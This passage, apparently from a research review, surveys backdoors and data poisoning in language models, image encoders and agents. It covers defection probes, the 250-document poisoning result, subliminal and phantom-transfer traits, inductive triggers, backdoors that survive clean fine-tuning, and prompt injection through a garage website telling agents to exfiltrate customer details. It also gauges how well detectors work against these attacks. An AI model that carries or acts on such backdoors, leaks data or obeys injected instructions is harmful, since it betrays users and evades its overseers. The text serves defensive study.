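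### Simple probes and their limits

Anthropic later found that the same models were surprisingly easy to catch in the act. It built what it calls a defection probe, which reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model is about to misbehave. To build one, the defender gives the model a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". The defender records the activations *h* at a middle layer for both texts and subtracts one from the other. For a new prompt *x*, the probe calculates:

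- score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · ( *h*(yes) − *h*(no) )

If the difference between the two answers is (2, −1), a prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 5 and one with activations (0, 2) scores −2. A high score means the prompt has moved the model toward the dangerous answer.

Using one such pair of texts, the method distinguished prompts that activated the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the pair contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. It also worked on models with other backdoors and training methods, and it found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

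Anthropic doubted that its result would carry over to other models. The difference between triggered and ordinary coding questions dominated the activations in the middle layers, so even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The way the researchers planted the backdoor may have made it unusually easy to detect.

A probe also can't raise an alarm until the trigger appears in a prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one for release. False alarms could still be a problem during monitoring. Suppose the insurer uses a language model to answer claim letters, and its probe flags every letter with the trigger but also 1% of the others. If one letter in 100,000 contains the trigger, staff would have to check about 1,000 harmless letters for every one that does.

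In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off other backdoors using the direction that a defection probe had found. Suppressing this direction reduced the attack success rate by 44% for a backdoor that made the model drop its restrictions, but by 4% or less for three of the six backdoors. Adding it to clean prompts produced the planted behaviour between 41% and 100% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe picks up a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features that activate a backdoor. The experiment tested whether the direction can control backdoor behaviour, so it does not directly measure how well such a probe detects backdoors.

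### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks on language models by the share of the training data an attacker controlled. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that share was what mattered. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

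The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

| Poisoned documents | Result in the main pre-training experiments |
|---|---|
| 100 | No reliable backdoor in any model |
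| 250 | A backdoor in all four sizes; perplexity rose by more than 200 |
| 500 | The same, with very similar progress during training at all four sizes |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. In earlier experiments, the attacker was assumed to control 0.1% of the data, which would be roughly 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model.

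One likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batches, so that fewer steps included poison, the attack needed more examples. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean data.

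The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

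Percentage quotas for contributors are a weak control because the number of examples they allow grows with the dataset. A quota of 0.5% lets one contributor supply 50 examples in a set of 10,000, but 5,000 in a set of a million. If a few hundred poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor in either case, the larger project needs a much lower percentage.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor may not extend to every behaviour or every model. Producing gibberish is a simple task, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. The fine-tuning experiments did cover compliance with harmful requests, but in those the attacker poisoned the last stage of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic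 safety training. A backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text.

### Why fine-tuning data favours insiders

An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages cannot know whether a developer will collect them, whether they will pass the filters, or whether later training will weaken their effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. Anthropic likewise argues that getting material into the training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

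Employees and contractors who write fine-tuning data already have a way to insert poisoned examples. Some can also read the filtering code and write examples that will pass the filters. Their examples enter near the end of training, so there is less clean data afterward that might gradually remove the backdoor.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its letter-answering model on 10,000 example replies, written in equal numbers by 20 people. Each person writes 500, twice the 250 documents in the pre-training experiment. The number of poisoned replies needed depends on the model and the behaviour, so 250 may not be enough, but one dishonest writer would have a realistic chance of supplying enough.

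The small size of the dataset also helps the defender. The insurer could read all 10,000 replies, which nobody can do with a pre-training corpus. Banerjee and Aarne point out that simple attacks like those in *Sleeper Agents* leave the trigger in plain text, where a reviewer might notice it. Rules that limit who can edit the dataset would help too, but they don't stop people from misusing access their work requires.

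### A filter that catches 99.9% of the poison

Banerjee and Aarne use a short calculation to argue that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poison to backdoor a large model. They start from 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,500 tokens. If a filter catches a share *r* of the poison, the attacker has to supply this much for the required amount to get through:

- poison supplied = poison required / (1 − *r*)

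They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and a training corpus of 100 trillion tokens. At *r* = 0.999, the attacker must supply 287,500 / 0.001 = 287.5 million tokens.

| Poison caught | Documents supplied | Tokens supplied | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.0000003% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

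The arithmetic is correct, but Banerjee and Aarne judge the result by the poisoned documents' share of the corpus, although in the experiment they build on, the count mattered. Measured by count, the filter makes the attacker's job a thousand times larger. One person might write 250 documents in a few days, but getting 250,000 into a developer's corpus is a large operation that somebody might notice.

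The formula also treats each poisoned document as having an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the filter. Poisoned documents that teach the same behaviour usually resemble one another, so a filter that recognises one will probably recognise most of the rest. If the filter misses that type of document altogether, 250 are enough, but if it catches the whole type, even millions may fail. The defender cannot tell which will happen from an average detection rate of 99.9% across many kinds of attack.

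Several of the inputs are also uncertain. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which would raise the total at 99.9% to 420 million, but this makes little difference to the argument. It is much less certain that the figure of 250 documents applies to a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment, particularly if the attacker wants something more useful than gibberish.

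Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that their calculation ignores false alarms. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, it would discard about a trillion tokens, and only around one in 3,500 removed tokens would be poison. Developers might loosen such a filter to save good data.

The calculation applies to an outsider who cannot see the filter. An insider who knows what the filter misses, or who can add documents after filtering, may need to supply only the original 250.

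### The claim about DeepSeek-R1

Banerjee and Aarne say that one person has already backdoored a major model from outside the company that developed it. According to them, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 on the text, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. They present this as proof that such attacks are happening in the wild.

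Their only source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and they cite no independent test. Such an attack is plausible, because developers train on public code and a small number of documents can be enough for some backdoors. But a phrase that gets a model to drop its restrictions may be an ordinary jailbreak, which needs no planted response. DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak in CAISI's 2025 tests. It might also be prompt injection, if the model can search the web and finds the text while answering, then follows the instructions in it.

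A convincing test would give the planted phrase, and several others in the same style, to both R1 and a similar model whose training ended before the text appeared online. The case for a backdoor would be strong if only the planted phrase worked, and if it worked only in R1 and without web access. Anyone can download R1's weights, so outsiders could run much of this test. DeepSeek's training records could show whether the text was in the data. Without such evidence, the episode is better described as an unverified claim than as the first known backdoor in a production model.

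### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model with a fondness for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those lists became fond of owls too. Reviewers normally look for examples that display the unwanted behaviour, but in these lists they would have found only numbers.

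The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose *a* sets how strongly the model favours owls, and the model's output on a number task is 0.5*a* + *b*. Teacher and student both start with *a* and *b* at 0. Raising the teacher's *a* to 1 then changes its output from 0 to 0.5.

The student now trains to produce 0.5 as well. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, one step raises the student's *a* to 0.025 and its *b* to 0.05. The student now favours owls slightly more, although its training data contained only a number. If the student had a different base model, its output might be −0.5*a* + *b*. The same training step would then lower *a* to −0.025, and the preference would not carry over.

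This toy model leaves out the effect of the training algorithm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that one trait passed from teacher to student with the adaptive training algorithm that developers commonly use, but not with plain gradient descent.

Many developers train models on the outputs of other models because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Subliminal learning matters most when the two models are related, as when a company trains a new version on text from an earlier one, or when the company and its data supplier build on the same open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each example and taking special care with text from the model being trained. The insurer should therefore ask a supplier of machine-written replies which base model it used. A different base model would reduce this risk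 but would not make the data safe.

### Data that passes an informed review

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) adapted the idea to also work between unrelated models. A teacher model that favoured a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, answered ordinary requests, and the researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject. The remaining data looked as if it was meant to teach a model to be brief, yet student models fine-tuned on it often named the subject when asked for their favourite country or president.

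The attack survived 11 defences applied to the training data. One used a language model to judge every example, given the target and a description of how the attack worked. Another paraphrased every answer. The table gives the share of questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target after fine-tuning. That share stayed near zero for models trained on clean data.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | After the informed judge | After rewriting | Poisoned examples the judge caught |
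|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 1.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 5.8% |

The judge made little difference to the new attack, although a less informed version of it caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, the methods from 2018, also made little difference. Even a classifier trained on examples of the poison for these four targets stopped only the attack that favoured Stalin.

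Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version, in which mentions of Reagan led the model to favour Catholicism. The informed judge and the rewriting also failed against this version. Direct questioning of the finished models exposed the version without a trigger in every test, though it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. It worked much less well on the backdoored models.

A person who contributes only a small part of a dataset would struggle to use this attack. All the examples were poisoned in the main experiments, and half were in the backdoor experiment. Success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, unlike in the work of Souly and colleagues. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The attack therefore suits a supplier who delivers the whole dataset or an engineer who runs the model that writes it.

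The experiments also tested only a preference for a subject, which is far less than a secret loyalty, and used only datasets of short answers. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. Draganov and colleagues noticed nothing suspicious in the samples, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

### Triggers that never appear in the data

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes backdoors in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from a pattern, so neither has to appear in the training data. Suppose the training examples teach a model to write like whoever held a certain public office in the year given in the prompt, but leave out the year when a notorious swindler held it. The model might deceive people when a prompt gives that year, even though no example mentioned the swindler or any deception.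 Searching the dataset for repeated phrases or harmful answers would not reveal this backdoor.

The same paper reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names that fell out of use after the 1830s led it to adopt a 19th-century persona, even on questions unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. Draganov and colleagues have since detected poisoned examples in two of the datasets from Betley and colleagues' paper. A language model given a description of the attack caught all the poisoned examples in both datasets, with almost no false alarms. A comparison of word frequencies caught all of them in one dataset and none in the other. A real reviewer would not have a description of the attack, so these results show that the data contains recognisable clues but not that a company would find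 them in time.

### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

A company might test a supplier's data by fine-tuning a spare model on it and looking for odd behaviour before adding the data to its main dataset. Clarke and colleagues found that this test can miss a backdoor that appears only after the company mixes in its own clean examples.

In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing a particular first name. A student model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher wrote without the instruction, in response to prompts with other names or no name. With this added data, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not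 have this effect.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour with poison alone | After adding similar clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names, same model | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule, same model | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits, small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment, the planted behaviour was giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which the untrained model did 4.3% of the time. In the fourth, the classifier learned to apply the trigger to unpoisoned digits.

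The explanation that Clarke and colleagues offer starts from the fact that every poisoned example contains both the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (the name). From these examples alone, the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and training tends to attribute it to the task. The backdoor then stays silent in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the task is not the cause, so the model connects German with the name. They express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, *L*:

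- *L* = 1 / ( 1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*_c) )

Here *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.37 with 1,000 closely matching clean examples and to 0.76 with 100,000. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the formula reproduces the shape of the results but does not predict them.

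The Qwen model needed about 500 poisoned number lists to show the effect, however many clean lists accompanied them, although extreme dilution weakened the effect. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed it in the German experiment. The language-model experiments used two small open-weight models, almost always with adapters instead of full fine-tuning. The automated judge in the bird-name experiment was lenient.

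Souly and colleagues found that clean data makes no difference, while *Phantom Transfer* reports that it weakens the poison. The effect seems to depend on whether the clean examples teach the model what the trigger means, contradict the planted behaviour, or do neither. A company therefore cannot set one safe count or percentage for all kinds of poison.

The insurer can at least test a supplier's data in the mixture it intends to use. It also has a clue to the trigger, because in this kind of backdoor the trigger must be something that the poisoned examples share and the clean ones lack. If every reply from one supplier opens with the same unusual greeting, the insurer could try prompts with that greeting on the test model, or standardise the greetings before training. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their number lists, the German answers disappeared. They suggest removing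 such marks of origin as a defence but have not tested it against an attacker who expects it.

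## Cleaning and inspecting open-weight models, from 2025

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually cannot see the data it was trained on, but it can train the model further and examine its parameters. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether these steps remove or detect backdoors. Further training on clean data left some backdoors almost intact, weakened another, and activated one that had been dormant. Most of the detectors tested missed the attack, and one that flagged every triggered input also flagged nearly every harmless one.

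### What further training did

Many companies fine-tune language models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a customer database or a web browser. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents send a user's details to an outside server when a trigger appeared. One agent served customers of a simulated shop and airline, and another browsed websites modelled on real ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on clean examples, as a customer unaware of the backdoors would.

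In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger, so the text itself contained nothing unusual. Once the input passed a certain number of tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, the confidential instructions an operator places before a conversation. Wen and colleagues planted this behaviour with programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic.

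*Poison-then-Hide* describes an attack on image encoders. The attacker plants a backdoor and suppresses it before publishing the model. The customer's fine-tuning then reactivates the backdoor.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate repair. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. The table shows only the first step, and "7B" means seven billion parameters.

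| Study | Model and task | Further training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, airline customer service | 1,000–5,000 clean examples | 98.1% | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, same task | 1,000–5,000 clean examples | 54.6% | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Web-browsing agent | Thousands of clean examples | 100% | 100% |
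| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, shop customer service | Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Probably Gemma 3 4B, revealing its system prompt | News articles, probably 3,000 | 100% just above the length threshold | About 40% |
| *Poison-then-Hide* | ResNet-50, satellite photographs | Clean photographs from a set of about 19,000 | 0.01% | 87.1% |
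| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, tool-using agent | Planting a second backdoor | About 100% | Backdoor erased in 56 of 100 runs |

The second row is hard to explain because Boisvert and colleagues say that the attack success rate remained above 90%, but they report a rate of 54.6% for the smaller agent on airline tasks before cleaning. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen some backdoors, but the two figures may also come from different test conditions. The result for the larger agent is easier to interpret.

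The 0.01% success rate for the satellite photographs offers little reassurance because it was measured before fine-tuning, when a customer has no working classifier to test. At that stage, the published encoder classified only 2.1% of these photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes.

### Why clean training sometimes fails

Training on clean data barely changes parameters that matter only when the trigger is present. None of the clean examples that Boisvert and colleagues used contained the trigger. The backdoor still worked every time, even after they retrained the web agent on the collection they had poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed.

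Their reinforcement-learning test had the same weakness. The agent earned a reward for completing a customer's task, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3% over three passes. Boisvert and colleagues say the backdoor survived because an agent can leak data and still finish the task, so the reward does not discourage leaking. But the 200 training tasks contained no trigger, so even a penalty for leaking would rarely have applied.

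A length trigger is different because ordinary texts can meet its condition by accident. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding long examples with correct answers to the poisoned training data. A backdoor that required one exact length succeeded 96.9% of the time with 20 such examples, but 78.1% with 100. The success rate of a backdoor that responded to any length above a threshold fell less, from 98.0% to 94.9%. Some of the news articles in the later clean training may also have been long enough to counteract the backdoor, which could help explain the fall to about 40%, though Wen and colleagues did not test this.

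The customer would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. After training on the news articles, the backdoored model classified 91.55% of them correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model built from a clean base.

How strongly the customer trains the model matters too. Boisvert and colleagues cleaned the customer-service agents at a tenth of the learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor. Their largest clean set had 5,000 examples, and the model went through it twice in batches of 32, for a total of only about 310 updates. Only 70 of the examples involved airline customers, and the rest were general tool-calling examples.

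Huang and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times as high and updated the model after every two examples, which may partly explain why they removed more backdoors. But a higher learning rate alone was not enough for Boisvert and colleagues. When they trained only a small adapter at the rate used to plant the backdoor, the attack still succeeded every time after 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

The examples used to teach a model a backdoor can also affect how long the backdoor lasts. Huang and colleagues replanted five backdoors that had survived further training, this time using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked equally well at first, but further training erased four of the five. A defender therefore can't judge how durable a backdoor is from a high initial success rate.

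### A backdoor that needs the customer's training

In *Poison-then-Hide*, the attacker imitates the customer's fine-tuning in advance. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder on data for a similar task, then searches for a trigger, a faint image pattern that has little effect on the original encoder but makes the fine-tuned copies assign images to the target class. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. A final round of training suppresses the response to the trigger while keeping the parameters close to those of the original encoder.

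Whether the backdoor still works after fine-tuning appears to depend on both the search for a trigger and the training on the ordinary task. Random noise and a regular wave pattern also worked as triggers immediately after poisoning, but fine-tuning mostly erased their effect. Among versions of the encoder with similarly strong backdoors, those that had learned the ordinary task better tended to have higher attack success after fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that the backdoor then relies on features the customer's training preserves. The accompanying mathematical analysis does not establish how the backdoor comes back.

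This attack is harder to stop than the latent backdoor of 2019, which failed when the customer retrained enough layers. This one worked even after the customer retrained the whole encoder. In a single test on a smaller network, it also succeeded 55.0% of the time when the customer trained only an adapter.

However, the attacker has to anticipate the customer's task and collect suitable pictures. The attack transferred well between two collections of satellite photographs. It did not transfer from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, although both collections have the same ten classes. When the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger made the model assign only 0.04% of eligible images to the target class.

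That last figure excludes images that already belong to the target class, which the study's other success rates include, and counts a success only if the trigger changes the model's answer. This stricter measure matters when there are few classes. In a test with two classes of tissue images, the older latent backdoor had an apparent success rate of 57.0%, but the trigger changed the answer to the target class for only 1.9% of eligible images. The newer attack succeeded 71.8% of the time by the stricter measure. The insurer has only three classes, so it should also compare the model's answers with and without a suspected trigger.

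### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender who does not know the original backdoor's trigger cannot write examples that teach the model to ignore it. The defender can, however, add a second backdoor with a chosen trigger and action, then write examples in which the chosen trigger appears but the agent behaves normally.

Huang and colleagues attempted this with 115 pairs of backdoors in one model. The triggers included a user's location, network address and language, and the actions included deleting files, sending money and changing a password. The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 pairs. In the other 100, the first step had these effects on the original backdoor:

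| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Model still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Fully persisted | 15 |

The 19 cases in the second row are possible because an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues had trained their agents to announce when they recognised a trigger, which let them measure recognition and action separately. In eight of the 19, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half of the time. The second round of training had apparently kept the link between the trigger and a special response but replaced the response. They also found this redirection in some of the backdoors they had counted as erased. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action for the new, known backdoor.

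The original backdoor never fully persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. This helps defenders only if they happen to choose the right type, and none of the four types worked reliably against all the others.

The second step, training the agent to ignore the known trigger, was more effective. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. When they taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they taught it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the planted action, the original rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Relatively few of these 40 runs involved backdoors that had fully persisted through the first step, so the results may overstate how well the second step works against the most persistent ones.

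An attacker can make the repair harder by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four backdoors, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78 original ones, or 36%. The second step still reduced the success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, training the model to ignore it also disabled 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models.

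These results are better than those of ordinary clean training, but Huang and colleagues report no runs that used only clean examples for the same amount of training, so it is unclear how much the known backdoor contributed. They used one eight-billion-parameter model and one set of agent tasks. In an example they examined more closely, the cleaned model behaved normally, but traces of the old trigger remained in its middle layers. They did not test whether later fine-tuning could restore the attack.

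Other repairs have also failed after further clean training. In *Poison-then-Hide*, pruning a fine-tuned image model reduced the attack success rate from 87.1% to 20.1%, but it also reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%. Further clean training restored accuracy to 92.4% and raised the attack success rate to 47.6%. A newer defence called MARTINI reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model to resist it, but the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time after another round of clean fine-tuning. Companies should retest a repaired model whenever they retrain it.

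### Comparing a model with its base

If a company has both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, it can subtract one set of parameters from the other. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights, which uses this difference to monitor the model while it is working. For each layer, the detector calculates:

- Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

It then finds the few directions that account for most of the change. Like Anthropic's defection probe, it scores an input by how strongly the layer's activations point along one of these directions and flags scores outside the range seen on ordinary inputs. The defender needs a trusted base model and a set of clean inputs that resemble those the model will receive.

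In the experiments, the detector flagged every task with a trigger, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. This made it almost useless for customer-service tasks and useless for web tasks.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the inputs they used to decide what was normal. For customer service, these were mostly general examples of calling tools, so genuine airline tasks looked abnormal. The web examples came from the same environment as the test tasks but still led to false alarms on all of them. Better examples might help, but the experiment does not show how much.

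The comparison shows where a publisher changed a model, but not why. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes parameters, and a backdoor planted in the base model would not show up as a difference.

### Detectors that do not compare parameters with a base model

Other detectors look for unusual words, try to reconstruct the trigger or the planted answer, or check how the model responds to altered inputs. Wen and colleagues tried three such detectors on models with a length trigger, and *Poison-then-Hide* tests several detectors for image models.

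| Detector | What it assumes | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The planted answer leaves a pattern in the language model's outputs | None of the length-triggered models | None of the clean models |
| Neural Cleanse | An unusually small patch can move images to the target class | 0 of 5 image models before fine-tuning, 1 of 5 after | 0 of 10 |
| DECREE | An unusually compact trigger affects the image encoder | 0 of 5 before fine-tuning, 0 of 5 after | 0 of 10 |
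| DeDe | A decoder reconstructs triggered images poorly | Little better than chance | 79–89% of clean images |

Neural Cleanse's single success was doubtful because the attacker's class was not among the five it ranked as most suspicious. Ten clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of ten.

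CLIP-Inspector, a detector designed for the CLIP family of models, which link images and text, did much better. It flagged all five backdoored models in the test. A repair based on the reconstructed trigger reduced the attack success rate to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95.07%. However, the insurer could not apply the method directly to a different kind of image classifier.

Word filters work poorly against backdoors triggered by text length. ONION removes words that seem improbable in their context, but this backdoor had no trigger word to remove. ONION's most aggressive setting shortened texts from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, which lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5% because some texts became too short to trigger the backdoor.

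STRIP worked on some texts for the opposite reason. It mixes each input with other clean texts and measures how much the model's answers vary. With *p*ᵢ as the probability of answer *i*, the measure is entropy:

- *H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

*H* is 1 if the model gives two answers equally often and 0 if it always gives the same answer. A value of 0 suggests that a trigger may be controlling the result. For inputs of 65–70 tokens, the average entropy was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in the clean one. But STRIP had added about 60 tokens to each input, enough to pass the 90-token threshold. For inputs of 25–34 tokens, many of the mixed texts stayed below the threshold and the averages were 1.04 and 0.98, so the test could not tell the two models apart.

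Wen and colleagues point out that a defender who suspects a length trigger can test for it by asking similar questions of many different lengths. In their experiment, the model revealed its system prompt 15% of the time when the input was four tokens below the threshold and 100% of the time when it was three tokens above. Varying the length in small steps should reveal such a jump.

Wen and colleagues also tested what triggered the attacker's answer. Language models receive a position number for each token, and they changed these numbers while leaving short texts unchanged. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Adding 50 blank tokens that the model ignored had no effect. The trigger was therefore the spread of positions among the tokens the model used, not the length of the input.

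This kind of backdoor can activate without an attacker present. In another test, Wen and colleagues trained a model to prepare an email containing the conversation history once a chat grew long enough. It did so in 1% of chats below 500 tokens and 75% of those above 700. They counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the model may not have copied every chat in full. The danger also depends on whether the surrounding software sends such emails without human approval.

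The detectors in these studies cover only some of the available approaches. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that detectors for agents could build on newer work, including a 2026 method by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft that extracts and reconstructs triggers from language models. A detector for agents would also need to consider the whole task, because an agent may have a legitimate reason to send a customer's address to a delivery company but not to anyone else.

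### Checking the examples an agent learns from

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model into an agent can inspect its own training examples, even if it cannot inspect the publisher's. Many companies generate these examples by recording a stronger "teacher" agent as it performs tasks. An outsider can hide harmful instructions in a website or tool that the teacher uses. If the teacher follows them, its harmful action becomes a training example for the new agent.

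Suppose the insurer trains an agent on recordings of a teacher that looks up repair prices. A dishonest garage could hide instructions on its website that tell any visiting agent to send customer details to an outside address. The garage only needs the teacher to visit the page, follow the instructions and produce a recording that passes the insurer's checks, so it doesn't need access to the insurer's dataset or training system.

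Boisvert and colleagues tested this with a web agent and a customer-service agent. About 2.3% of the web examples and 5% of the customer-service examples contained a successful attack. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the success rate of the hidden instructions from 41% to 91.7% on the web agent and from 17% to 100% on the customer-service agent. The attack therefore combines prompt injection with data poisoning, since training makes an agent much more likely to obey instructions it already sometimes obeyed.

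Screening helped in one case, when AprielGuard, a model that checks text for harmful content, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones. In the customer-service data, it caught only 9.7% of the poisoned examples and flagged 6.5% of the clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 20.8% of the poisoned customer-service examples but also flagged 50.3% of the clean ones, largely because customer-service conversations contain addresses and payment details. Two other screening models caught no poisoned examples in either dataset.

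AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for a working backdoor because 225 examples had some effect in their direct-poisoning tests. But a 99.1% success rate in those tests required 454 examples, and the team did not retrain an agent on the filtered data. Their case is stronger for customer service, where the most sensitive filter would leave 158 poisoned examples and 100 had produced a 97.1% success rate.

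Screening the agent's behaviour in use did not make up for this. With two monitoring models, the attack success rate barely changed on the customer-service agent and remained between 84.6% and 92.7% on the web agent. A simple rule about where an agent may send data could work better than judging whether each message looks harmful. The insurer could let its agent contact only approved repair firms and require a person to approve any new destination. An attacker might still misuse a permitted tool, for example by changing an account or emailing information through an approved service.

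### What a buyer can do

A buyer with a trusted copy of the base model can often avoid the suspect version by fine-tuning the base model on the buyer's own data. The resulting model excludes anything the publisher of the suspect version added during fine-tuning. This is practical for the insurer, which already retrains its classifier every month, but other companies may buy a fine-tuned model because they lack the data to make their own. The base model must also be trustworthy, which a signature alone cannot establish.

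If the buyer wants to keep the fine-tuned model, a clean reference can help repair it. MIMIC, one of the defences tested in *Poison-then-Hide*, trains a new encoder to preserve useful information from the suspect one, guided by a reference encoder. The table compares a clean reference with a pruned model used in its place.

| When the defender applied MIMIC | Reference | Attack success after repair | Attack success after more clean training |
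|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's fine-tuning | Clean | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Before the customer's fine-tuning | Pruned | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| After the customer's fine-tuning | Clean | 0.3% | 6.7% |
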